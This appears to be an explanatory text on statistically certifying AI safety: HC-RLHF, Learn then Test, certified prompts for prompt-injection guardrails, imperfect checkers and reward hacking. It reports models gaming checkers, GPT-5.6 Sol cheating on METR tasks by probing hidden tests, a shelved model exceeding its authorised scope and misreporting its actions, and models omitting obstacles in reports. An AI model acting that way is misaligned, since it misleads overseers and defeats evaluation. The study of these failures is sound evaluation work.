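If that model fails, the pharmacy can't give the runner-up the same test and still claim 95% confidence. It can plan for several attempts by allowing an error of 2.5% on the first, 1.25% on the second, and so on. The first three attempts then need 368, 437 and 505 clean summaries, and the total error stays below 5% however many attempts it makes. Each attempt needs new leaflets as well as new summaries. If engineers retrain the model on its errors and test it on the same leaflets, a pass may only show that the model has learned those leaflets.

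### How HC-RLHF trains and tests a model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) introduces HC-RLHF, which combines fine-tuning with a test on held-out data. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a model using a reward learned from people's preferences. HC-RLHF extends Safe RLHF (Dai and colleagues, 2023), which limits the average of a learned harm score during training but doesn't guarantee that the finished model meets the limit.

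The guarantee in HC-RLHF comes from the Seldonian framework, which Thomas and colleagues proposed in 2019. The user states a requirement and a maximum probability $\delta$ that the algorithm returns a model that violates it. The algorithm may also return no model.

1. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harm. A reward model learns from the first set of comparisons, and a cost model learns from the second.
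2. The algorithm divides the remaining prompts into a training set and a test set.
3. It fine-tunes the language model on the training prompts for a high reward, with a deliberately strict limit on the average cost and the usual KL penalty. A multiplier enforces the limit.
4. The finished model answers the test prompts. The cost model scores these answers, and the algorithm computes an upper bound on the average cost.
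5. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

Let $\bar C$ be the average cost in a sample, $s$ the standard deviation of the costs and $\tau$ the limit. For $m$ test prompts, the upper bound in the fourth step is

$$U=\bar C+t_m\frac{s}{\sqrt m},$$

where $t_m$ comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 1.28 for $\delta=0.1$ and a large sample. Suppose 4,000 answers have an average cost of −0.5 with a standard deviation of 5. The bound is about −0.4, so the model passes with a limit of zero. With an average of −0.05, the bound would be 0.05 and the algorithm would return no solution, even though the measured average is within the limit.

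A model that only just meets the limit in training would often fail this test. Training also checks the cost again and again on the same prompts, which makes a candidate look better than it is. The constraint in training is therefore

$$\bar C+Ks\le\tau,\qquad K=\frac{4\,t_B}{\sqrt B}+\frac{2\,t_m}{\sqrt m},$$

where $B$ is the number of answers in each training batch. Chittepu and colleagues chose the factors 4 and 2 by experiment. With $B=128$ and $m=4{,}000$, $K$ is about 0.5, so the average cost has to be half a standard deviation below the limit. The final test requires a margin of only 0.02 standard deviations. A bad choice of $K$ can make the model less helpful or more likely to fail, but it can't invalidate the guarantee, which depends only on the held-out test.

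### What the guarantee covers

The theorem guarantees that the probability of returning a model whose average cost exceeds the limit is at most $\delta$. Declining to return a model counts as safe, so the probability that a returned model is unacceptable can be greater than $\delta$. For example, if training always produced models just over the limit and $\delta=0.1$, the algorithm would return about one in ten of them, and every model it returned would violate the requirement. After "No Solution Found", a developer may go back to the original model, but the guarantee covers that model only if it passes its own test.

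The guarantee covers the average of a learned cost over new prompts from the same distribution as the test prompts. Individual responses can still be unsafe, since low costs can offset high ones. To certify a violation rate instead, a developer could count the test answers with a cost above zero and compute a Clopper–Pearson bound. If none of 4,000 answers had a cost above zero, the violation rate according to the cost model would be at most 0.058% with 90% confidence.

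The zero point of the cost is also doubtful. The cost model estimates the probability that people find answer $y_1$ more harmful than answer $y_2$ as

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(C(x,y_1)-C(x,y_2))}} .$$

Only the difference between the two costs affects how well they fit people's comparisons. Adding 5 to every cost would leave the fit unchanged, but could turn an average of −4 into +1 and change the result of the test. Safe RLHF adds training terms that push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it. HC-RLHF omits these terms, so the comparisons don't determine whether zero separates harmful from harmless answers.

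(The printed algorithm also compares the bound on the raw cost with zero instead of $\tau$. The two are the same for $\tau=0$, but with a stricter limit such as −4, the printed test would certify only an average cost of at most zero. This is probably a slip, because the stated requirement subtracts $\tau$.)

The t-test assumes that the test costs are independent and that their average follows a normal distribution. This is usually a good approximation for large samples, but rare, extreme costs can make it a poor one. If one answer in 10,000 has a cost of 2,000 and every other answer has a cost of −0.1, the true average is about +0.1 and the model is unacceptable. A test of 4,000 answers has a 67% chance of including no high-cost answers, in which case $s=0$, the bound is −0.1 and the model passes. The test would therefore accept this model in 67% of repetitions instead of at most 10%.

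Chittepu and colleagues also give a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't need a normal distribution. If every cost lies between $a$ and $b$, the upper bound is

$$U=\bar C+(b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}} .$$

With costs between −20 and 20 and 4,000 answers, Hoeffding's bound adds 0.68 to the average. The t-test adds 0.10 if the standard deviation is 5, and Hoeffding's bound would need about 180,000 answers to add as little. In the example with rare costs of 2,000, Hoeffding's bound adds about 34, so the model is correctly rejected. The bound requires a known range, which a learned cost may not have. The developer can clip the cost to a range, but the guarantee then applies to the average of the clipped cost.

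### Results on three language models

Chittepu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B with Safe RLHF and with HC-RLHF, using the same reward and cost models for both methods. When both methods' answers had costs below zero, the HC-RLHF answer had the higher reward 70.2% of the time for Llama and 92.2% for Qwen2.5. Between 97% and 99% of HC-RLHF answers counted as safe, depending on the model and on whether the HC-RLHF answer had the higher or lower reward.

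They also used GPT-4o mini as a judge. The overall comparison used prompts from eight categories of harm, and the other comparisons used 100 unseen test prompts.

| Model | Judged on | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | Overall | 28% | 55% | 17% |
| | Helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| | Harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Overall | 35% | 45% | 20% |
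| | Helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| | Harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |

HC-RLHF did better every time, and Chittepu and colleagues report a similar trend for Qwen2-1.5B. Its advantage in helpfulness is fairly clear, but its advantage in harmlessness is two standard errors or less for both models and could be partly due to chance.

To check the guarantee, they ran HC-RLHF 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, with 1,000 resampled training prompts each time, a limit of zero and $\delta=0.1$. All 30 models passed the safety test and met the limit on a large separate dataset. If the runs were independent, 30 successes would support a failure rate of at most 9.5% with 95% confidence, just inside the permitted 10%. The experiment shows that the strict constraint produced acceptable models, but not how reliably the safety test catches bad ones, because it never had to reject any.

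In another experiment, Llama was trained once for each of five limits (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12), with 72,000 training prompts and 4,000 test prompts. HC-RLHF met all five limits. Safe RLHF met the first three and missed the last two. The margin in training may explain the difference, and Safe RLHF might have done as well if trained with a lower limit than the one it had to meet.

### Choosing a threshold with a risk bound

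Sometimes the developer keeps the model fixed and chooses only a setting of the system around it. Suppose a detector scores each of the pharmacy's summaries for suspected invented claims. The pharmacy hands out a summary if its score is below a cutoff, and otherwise hands out the official leaflet. A lower cutoff stops more invented claims but withholds more good summaries. The pharmacy wants the highest cutoff at which at most 1% of patients receive an invented claim. People have checked 2,000 summaries to help it choose.

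Learn then Test, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2021, treats this as a set of hypothesis tests:

1. List the possible cutoffs before looking at the checked summaries.
2. For each cutoff, test the hypothesis that the risk is above 1%.
3. Correct for the number of tests, for example by dividing the permitted error among them.
4. Choose any cutoff for which the test rejects that hypothesis, such as the one that withholds the fewest summaries.

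With 20 cutoffs and a total error of 5%, a cutoff passes if it would have let through at most 8 invented claims in the 2,000 summaries. A single cutoff fixed in advance could let through up to 12 and still pass. With at least 95% confidence, every accepted cutoff meets the limit, so the pharmacy can choose among them by any criterion. The settings don't need a natural order, so the same procedure works for prompts or whole models.

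Conformal risk control, published by Angelopoulos and colleagues in 2024, uses the order of the cutoffs. Lowering the cutoff can never let through more invented claims. If $k$ is the number let through among $n$ checked summaries, the method takes the highest cutoff with

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1}\le\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted risk. The extra 1 in the numerator treats the next summary as if it contained an invented claim. For a graded loss between 0 and 1, $k$ is the sum of the losses. With 2,000 summaries and a limit of 1%, the method allows 19 invented claims instead of 8, and it needs no correction for the number of cutoffs.

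Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee than Learn then Test because it limits only the average risk over repeated samples of checked summaries, just as conformal prediction limits its average error rate. If the pharmacy can adjust the cutoff finely, nearly half of all samples would give a cutoff whose risk is slightly above 1%. A pharmacy that will calibrate its system once and use it for years therefore has good reason to prefer Learn then Test.

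### Certifying a prompt for an automated judge

*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) applies Learn then Test to guardrails, which screen text for a language model. Each guardrail is itself a language model that reads a request or an answer and replies BLOCK or ALLOW. Many commercial models don't reveal their token probabilities, so the developer has no score on which to set a cutoff and can adjust only the system prompt, which tells the guardrail what to block.

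Jawad and colleagues propose two methods for finding the prompt that lets through the most harmless text while missing at most a fraction $\alpha$ of attacks. They use training examples to write the prompts, held-out examples both to certify the prompts and to choose among them, and a separate test set to evaluate the chosen prompt.

Certified Prompt Search (CPS) first generates 20 candidate prompts by running an automatic prompt optimiser on each of 20 random samples from the training data. It then runs all 20 on held-out attacks and computes a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on each prompt's missed-attack rate, dividing the permitted error of 10% among the prompts. Among the prompts whose bound is at most $\alpha$, it picks the one that lets through the most held-out harmless text. If none qualifies, it returns no prompt.

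Certification can be demanding with little data. Deepset, one of the test collections, provides 149 attacks for certification. To be certified for a miss rate of at most 10%, a prompt may miss no more than five of them, or 3.4%.

The second method, CRISP, uses certification results to write better prompts. In each round, a language model rewrites the best certified prompt to block harmless text less often and the most promising uncertified prompt to miss fewer attacks. After 20 rounds, there can be 41 prompts. A simple correction for 41 tests would not be enough, because each new prompt depends on earlier results from the same held-out attacks.

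CRISP therefore limits what the rewriting program learns about the held-out attacks, with a method called Guess-and-Check:

1. It computes an upper bound on the missed-attack rate from the training data. If this bound is already above $\alpha$, it rejects the prompt without using the held-out attacks.
2. Otherwise it computes the corresponding bound from the held-out attacks. If the training bound is the higher of the two, it releases only the training bound.
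3. If the training bound was too optimistic, it releases a rounded estimate from the held-out attacks and records a failure.

Because the replies are restricted, only a limited number of histories can occur, and the error allowance covers all of them. The allowance for each check shrinks as checks and failures accumulate. The search stops when the remaining allowance is too small for another rounded estimate. The rewriting program never sees the held-out harmless examples, so they are still fresh data when CRISP makes its final choice.

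The table gives results for prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions for the model into a message or document. Each cell shows the share of test attacks missed, then the share of harmless text let through. A dash means the method certified no prompt.

| Judge | Collection | Limit on missed attacks | CPS | CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | BIPIA | 10% | 6% / 84% | 2% / 58% |
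| | | 20% | 12% / 86% | 11% / 86% |
| | | 30% | 25% / 88% | 20% / 86% |
| | Deepset | 10% | – | 2% / 83% |
| | | 20% | 5% / 97% | 13% / 95% |
| | | 30% | 16% / 96% | 11% / 96% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | BIPIA | 10% | – | 1% / 78% |
| | | 20% | – | 14% / 85% |
| | | 30% | 17% / 86% | 18% / 89% |
| | Deepset | 10% | – | 4% / 94% |
| | | 20% | 9% / 99% | 5% / 99% |
| | | 30% | 15% / 100% | 9% / 100% |

Every certified prompt met its limit on the test set. CRISP found a prompt in all twelve settings and CPS in eight. Where both succeeded, CPS let through more harmless text three times, CRISP did so once, and they tied four times. The adaptive search therefore helps mainly by finding a certifiable prompt when a fixed list has none.

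Jawad and colleagues also tested guardrails that screen a model's answers, with a limit of 30%. On answers that might reveal a confidential system prompt, CPS missed 21% of violations and let through 78% of harmless answers, while CRISP missed 8% and let through 60%. MIPROv2, an ordinary prompt optimiser, beat CRISP on both measures, missing 6% and letting through 65%, but it came with no certificate. On answers that might reveal private data, CPS missed 15% of violations and CRISP missed 22%, and both let through about 97% of harmless answers.

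A single test per setting can't show how often the procedure fails, so the researchers reran CRISP on 50 random divisions of the BIPIA data. With a limit of 20%, it certified a prompt 49 times, and the missed-attack rate on the test set was within the limit each time. With a limit of 30%, it succeeded all 50 times. The missed-attack rates averaged 9% and 15%, so the method is quite conservative here. The 50 divisions overlapped because they drew on one pool of about 1,500 examples of each kind, so they are weaker evidence than 50 fresh datasets would be.

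The certificate applies to one attempt per attack. When an attacker could try up to 100 variants of each of 30 attacks, the CRISP prompt certified at 10% let through at most 7% of them, compared with 80% for a prompt from the optimiser GEPA. But that CRISP prompt also blocked 42% of harmless text, which may explain some of its resistance. The guarantee for harmless text is loose. With the 897 harmless BIPIA examples and an extra 5% chance of error, it only places the chosen CPS prompt within about 12 percentage points of the best certified one.

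### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

Companies that release large models make the same decision with less formal rules. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what work it had done. In some tests it did not accurately disclose its actions.

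OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the previous model, has one group of evaluations for obeying restrictions and another for avoiding deception. OpenAI also described GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, so Astra's successor had a recent result to match.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* describes the shelved model as more capable at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them. Jain said that it is difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. If OpenAI had averaged task completion with the two failing behaviours, the improvement in task completion could have hidden the failures. Instead, OpenAI treated the failures as sufficient reason to reject the model. In April 2025, it had released the sycophantic GPT-4o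 update because the overall metrics were good, without testing for sycophancy.

The public knows which types of behaviour failed, but little about the tests. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, and that the original *Wall Street Journal* report did not name them. The press accounts omit the scores, sample sizes and pass marks, and whether OpenAI set the pass marks before it saw the results. Readers of these accounts therefore can't work out how far the model missed the standard or how likely the tests were to reject an acceptable model. OpenAI was also under scrutiny at the time because its agents had broken into outside systems, and that scrutiny may have influenced the decision.

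OpenAI kept the underlying model for later versions. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* mentions plans to find the cause of the problems and to use further training to reward correct behaviour. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that its new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI released them anyway, so a measured decline in honest reporting isn't always enough for a veto. Outsiders don't have GPT-6.1's scores, so they can't tell whether its decline was larger or OpenAI applied a different standard.

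A company that repairs a rejected model and retests it on the same benchmark also has to allow for selection. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an example from tests for biological misuse. With the external filters switched off, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests on a benchmark about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request on that benchmark. Variants with the full production safeguards refused throughout. Because the same benchmark had exposed the fault, the updated variant's perfect result is weaker evidence about other dangerous requests than the same result on new prompts would be.

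## When the checker or the test inputs are wrong

A confidence bound covers only what the checker recorded, on inputs like those in the test. If the pharmacy's judge misses invented claims, 299 summaries can pass even though some contain such claims. The bound can also stop applying after release if the pharmacy hands out leaflets for a different mix of medicines.

### From the recorded rate to the true rate

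Let $p$ be the true violation rate, $m$ the share of violations that the checker misses, and $f$ the share of good outputs that it wrongly flags. The checker then records violations at the rate

$$q=(1-m)\,p+f\,(1-p),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{q-f}{1-m-f}.$$

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, applies the same relation to the rewards that a checker gives in training. The relation's denominator is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

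If the checker raises no false alarms, the true rate is $p=q/(1-m)$. A recorded rate of at most 1% then means a true rate of at most 1.25% if the checker misses 20% of violations, and at most 10% if it misses 90%. False alarms can only raise $q$, so even with them the true rate is at most $q/(1-m)$.

To use this bound, the pharmacy can estimate $m$ by running the checker on summaries with known violations. Jawad and colleagues use labelled attacks to bound the miss rate of their guardrails in this way. If the pharmacy's judge misses 20 of 200 known invented claims, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on $m$ is 15% at 97.5% confidence. If 368 fresh summaries then pass without a flag, the recorded rate is at most 1%, also at 97.5% confidence. Combining the two bounds gives a true rate of at most about 1.2% with 95% confidence.

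The calculation assumes that the 200 known violations are a random sample of the ones the model makes in use. Errors that an engineer invents for the test may be easier to spot. *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, a 2026 paper on stress-testing checkers with generated answers, similarly warns that a miss rate of zero on the generated cases does not mean a miss rate of zero on all possible outputs.

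False alarms cause a different problem when violations are rare. With $p=1\%$, $m=20\%$ and $f=5\%$, the checker flags 5.75% of summaries, and the pharmacy would reject a model that meets its 1% limit. The pharmacy can correct for this if it knows $f$ precisely. But it would estimate the true rate as 1.66% if it believed $f$ was 4.5%, and as 0.34% if it believed $f$ was 5.5%. Even with 2,000 good summaries to test the checker on, its estimate of $f$ would have a standard error of about half a percentage point.

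Checkers tend to err in different directions. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, where a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model acting as judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Some learned checkers accept far fewer wrong answers, such as a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of them but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

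A checker's miss rate measured on one model may not hold for another. In one case Gupta and Joshi describe, a judge without reference answers missed 32% of a weak model's errors and 83% of a stronger model's.

### Training against the checker

Fine-tuning rewards whatever the checker accepts, including the violations it misses. Suppose 5% of summaries contain an invented claim and the judge misses a fifth of these, so it records 4%. The pharmacy then fine-tunes the model with a pass-or-fail reward until the recorded rate is 1%. In the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, every accepted summary becomes 99/96 times as likely, whether or not it contains an invented claim. Missed violations therefore rise from 1% to 1.03% of all summaries. The judge now misses 51% of violations, and the true rate is 2.03%, compared with the 1.25% someone would calculate from the old miss rate.

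Training on graded scores can increase the share of violations that the judge misses. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. If the bias favours summaries with a confident but invented reassurance, training makes them more common. Suppose they reach 9% of all summaries, and another 1% contain invented claims that the judge catches. The recorded violation rate is still 1%, but the true rate is 10%, so the judge misses 90% of violations.

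In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) measured how the miss rate changes during training. They trained two language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the right answer, so they could plant an error in the checker and count exactly how many wrong answers it accepted. In one version, the checker accepted any answer within a set relative error of the right one. By about step 50 of 500, it accepted nearly all wrong answers, so almost every output earned the reward and the models stopped improving.

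In another version, the checker accepted any output that contained the word "python". The models started writing Python-like code and making up its result. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an exact checker. When the accepted word was "Certainly", the models mostly just opened with it and then reasoned correctly, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

The miss rate before training predicted these outcomes poorly. When Egashira and colleagues let the checker accept errors on only one side of the right answer, it accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, yet the models ended up worse. They suggest that the one-sided reward pushed the models to overestimate or underestimate.

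Errors that a model can't learn to trigger usually do less harm. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of the training questions. A Qwen model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. However, a Llama model collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

The arithmetic checker's faults were artificial, but learned judges have faults of their own, which a model can learn to exploit during training. Gupta and Joshi report that Zhao and colleagues trained a model against a judge that tended to accept generic opening phrases, and 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In an experiment by Li and colleagues, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

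Better judges can help reduce reward hacking, in which a model learns to please the judge instead of doing the task. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared scores from the judges used in training with those from a larger judge, gpt-oss-120b. All the trained models eventually got near-perfect scores from their training judges. When the training judges did not reason before scoring, the larger judge's scores showed severe reward hacking. When the training judges did reason, the larger judge's scores rose as well. This is encouraging, though answers that fool both judges would produce the same result.

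The same thing happens with images. In *iADD* (Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026), pictures of "a dog washing dishes" from two earlier fine-tuning methods become more cartoonish and over-saturated as the reward rises.

A fault in the checker matters only if the model finds it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) therefore tracks how much the share of all outputs that are both wrong and accepted ($pm$ in the notation above) has changed since the start of training. In one run, only 5 of 76,800 training samples used any of the loopholes under study, and the model never learned to exploit them.

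### Rejected solutions and accepted cheating

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source Python projects. A model reads the description of a fault and writes a repair, which counts as correct if it passes tests that the model never sees. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138 problems.

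In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, whose name the problem description never mentioned, so any repair that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description didn't ask for. One description covered a single fault, but its tests also checked repairs of two others.

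The 59.4% is a share of the audited problems, not the false-alarm rate $f$, and OpenAI deliberately audited problems that were hard for its model. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full set. A model that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%. The best score at the time was already 80.9%, which left little room for honest improvement.

The flawed tests held some models back more than others. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests needed a parameter that the description didn't clearly require, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. A model that has seen the answers can therefore score higher than one that programs better but hasn't seen them. The tests also accepted incorrect repairs. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated attack that found one for 28.5% of the sampled problems.

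OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. According to NeuronFeed, OpenAI later found serious flaws in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks.

The second measurement comes from METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. In June, it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes with a 50% success rate. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks by exploiting faults in the test environment. For example, in its intermediate submissions it hid code that revealed information about the hidden tests, and it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

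| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The choice of rule changes the estimate by a factor of more than 20. Counting cheating as success is hard to defend if the aim is to measure programming skill. Counting it as failure is stricter, but the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating, and any cheating that METR didn't detect still counts as success. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

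### Human labels and second opinions

The most direct way to correct for a faulty checker is to have people read a random sample of outputs, including those that passed. If they read only the flagged ones, they will find false alarms but no missed violations. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) has a language model re-examine answers that a rule-based checker rejected. This makes sense for a checker that mostly errs by rejecting correct answers, but it wouldn't catch wrong answers that a checker accepted.

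People are expensive, however, and a judge can read thousands of summaries for little money. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two. The judge labels a large random sample of $N$ outputs, and both the judge and people label a smaller random sample of $n$. With $V$ as the human label (1 for a violation, 0 otherwise) and $\hat V$ as the judge's, the estimate is

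$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat V_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(V_i-\hat V_i\big).$$

The first term is the judge's rate, and the second is the average amount by which the judge is wrong. Because the judge's bias cancels, the estimate is right on average however bad the judge is. The variance is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat V)}{N}+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(V-\hat V)}{n},$$

so the method saves the most work when the judge usually agrees with people.

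Suppose 5% of summaries contain an invented claim, and the judge misses 20% of these and wrongly flags 1% of good summaries. With 500 human labels alone, the estimated rate of bad summaries has a standard error of 0.97 percentage points. Adding the judge's verdicts on 10,000 other summaries reduces it to 0.66 points. Without the judge, that would take nearly 1,100 human labels. If the judge instead missed 90% of bad summaries and raised no false alarms, the 10,000 verdicts would only reduce the standard error to 0.93 points.

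Prediction-powered inference helps less when violations are rare. If people agree with the judge on all 500 summaries, the second term and its estimated variance are both zero, just as the ordinary interval has zero width after a test that finds no violations. An exact bound is more informative. If 500 human labels reveal no missed violations, we can be 95% confident that at most 0.6% of all summaries contain one. Lowering this bound to 0.1% takes 2,995 human labels with no missed violations, and a larger $N$ doesn't reduce that number.

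Human labels aren't perfect either. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared its panel of judges with human graders in medicine and science. The judges scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. Other benchmarks report agreement in this range between human graders. The pharmacy needs a written definition of an invented claim, or its readers will disagree too.

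A second checker not used in training can show whether the model has learned to exploit the first. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a stronger judge from another model family. Every 20 training steps, both judges grade the same answers, and the researchers track the share of criteria that the training judge marks as satisfied but the stronger judge rejects. If one judge's scores rise while the other's fall, this points to a problem other than a judge being too generous by a constant amount, which would only shift that judge's scores up.

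It is less safe to infer that two checkers are right because they agree. If each misses 20% of violations independently, both miss only 4% of them, but if they tend to miss the same ones, the figure can be as high as 20%. Judges do tend to make the same mistakes. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the votes of nine leading models were equivalent to only about two independent votes. The second checker also stops being independent once developers use it to choose which version to keep, because they will favour versions that happen to benefit from its faults.

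Egashira and colleagues tried using an exact checker for some of the training steps. Using it on one step in ten prevented most of the stalling, but the collapse caused by "python" stopped only when they used it on every second step. In most cases, the models kept the behaviour that triggered the fault and combined it with correct reasoning. Their answers improved, but the faulty checker still came to accept every wrong one. A clean test with that checker would give no bound, since $1-m$ would be zero.

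When people still disagree about some cases after looking again, the pharmacy can report those cases separately. If 8 of 1,000 summaries clearly contain an invented claim and readers can't agree about another 15, the rate in the sample is between 0.8% and 2.3%, before any allowance for sampling error. Leaving out the 15 would give 0.81%, but that treats the disputed summaries as if they contained invented claims at the same rate as the others. METR's three estimates are a more extreme example of such a range, and publishing only the first would have hidden how much the result depends on the scoring rule.

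### A different mix of inputs

Even with a perfect checker, a test measures the violation rate only for the mix of requests it contains. Suppose the model gets the dose wrong in 0.5% of summaries for tablets and 10% of those for children's liquid medicines. If 95% of the test requests are for tablets and 5% are for children's medicines, the overall rate is 0.975%, just inside a 1% limit. If children's medicines rise to 20% of requests in winter, the overall rate becomes 2.4%, even though the rate for each type has not changed.

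The pharmacy can correct for this without a new test by giving each tested summary the weight $\pi'_g/\pi_g$, where $\pi_g$ is the share of its type $g$ in the test and $\pi'_g$ is the new share. Each summary for a child's medicine then counts four times, and each summary for tablets counts 0.84 times. The correction works if three conditions hold:

- The pharmacy knows the new shares.
- Every type in the new mix also appears in the test.
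- The violation rate within each type has stayed the same.

The last condition fails if most of the extra winter prescriptions are for one syrup with a confusing leaflet, because the violation rate for children's medicines will then rise too. Dividing the medicines into narrower types helps but leaves fewer tested summaries of each. The checker may also miss more violations for some types than for others, so the pharmacy should reweight human labels as well as the checker's verdicts.

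Reweighting also makes the estimate noisier, because it gives more weight to types that were rare in the test. With 3,000 tested summaries, of which 150 are for children's medicines, the standard error of the overall rate grows from 0.18 to 0.50 percentage points. If the pharmacy expects the mix to change, it should test more summaries for children's medicines from the start.

When nobody can predict the new shares, a separate bound for each type is more useful. If all the bounds hold, the overall rate can't exceed the highest of them, whatever the mix. In a related approach, Neupane and colleagues report their image test results separately for common prompts and rare ones, meaning those where the original model seldom earns a high reward.

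No weight can correct for a type that the test left out, because there are no results to multiply. Suppose the test bounds the violation rate at 1%, and the pharmacy then adds injections, which were absent from the test and make up 3% of new requests. If every summary for an injection were wrong, the overall rate could reach

$$0.97\times 1\%+3\%=3.97\% .$$

A lower bound would need either new tests or an argument that injections resemble medicines already tested. HC-RLHF's guarantee has the same limitation because it assumes stable prompts.

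### Users who search for failures

Reweighting assumes that requests arrive in stable proportions. A user who wants the model to fail chooses each request based on earlier answers, so there are no stable proportions to estimate.

Suppose a public chatbot gives dangerous advice for one wording in 10,000. A random test of 299 wordings has a 3% chance of including a bad one. A user who tries 10,000 random wordings has a 63% chance of finding one, and a user who learns from the answers may need far fewer attempts. The wording works every time, and the user can post it online. The violation rate among people who copy it is then 100%, even though the average over the original distribution was 0.01% and the test's bound of 1% was correct.

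Developers can hire people or use another model to search for failures, but a search that finds nothing doesn't rule out failures that a more persistent or inventive person could find. The model being tested can also find faults in the tests, as when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated by exploiting faults in METR's tasks.

The pharmacy can avoid part of the problem by restricting what the sampler can return. For example, a grammar that fixes the opening dose works no matter how a user words the request, as long as the reference entry is correct and the program looks up the right medicine.
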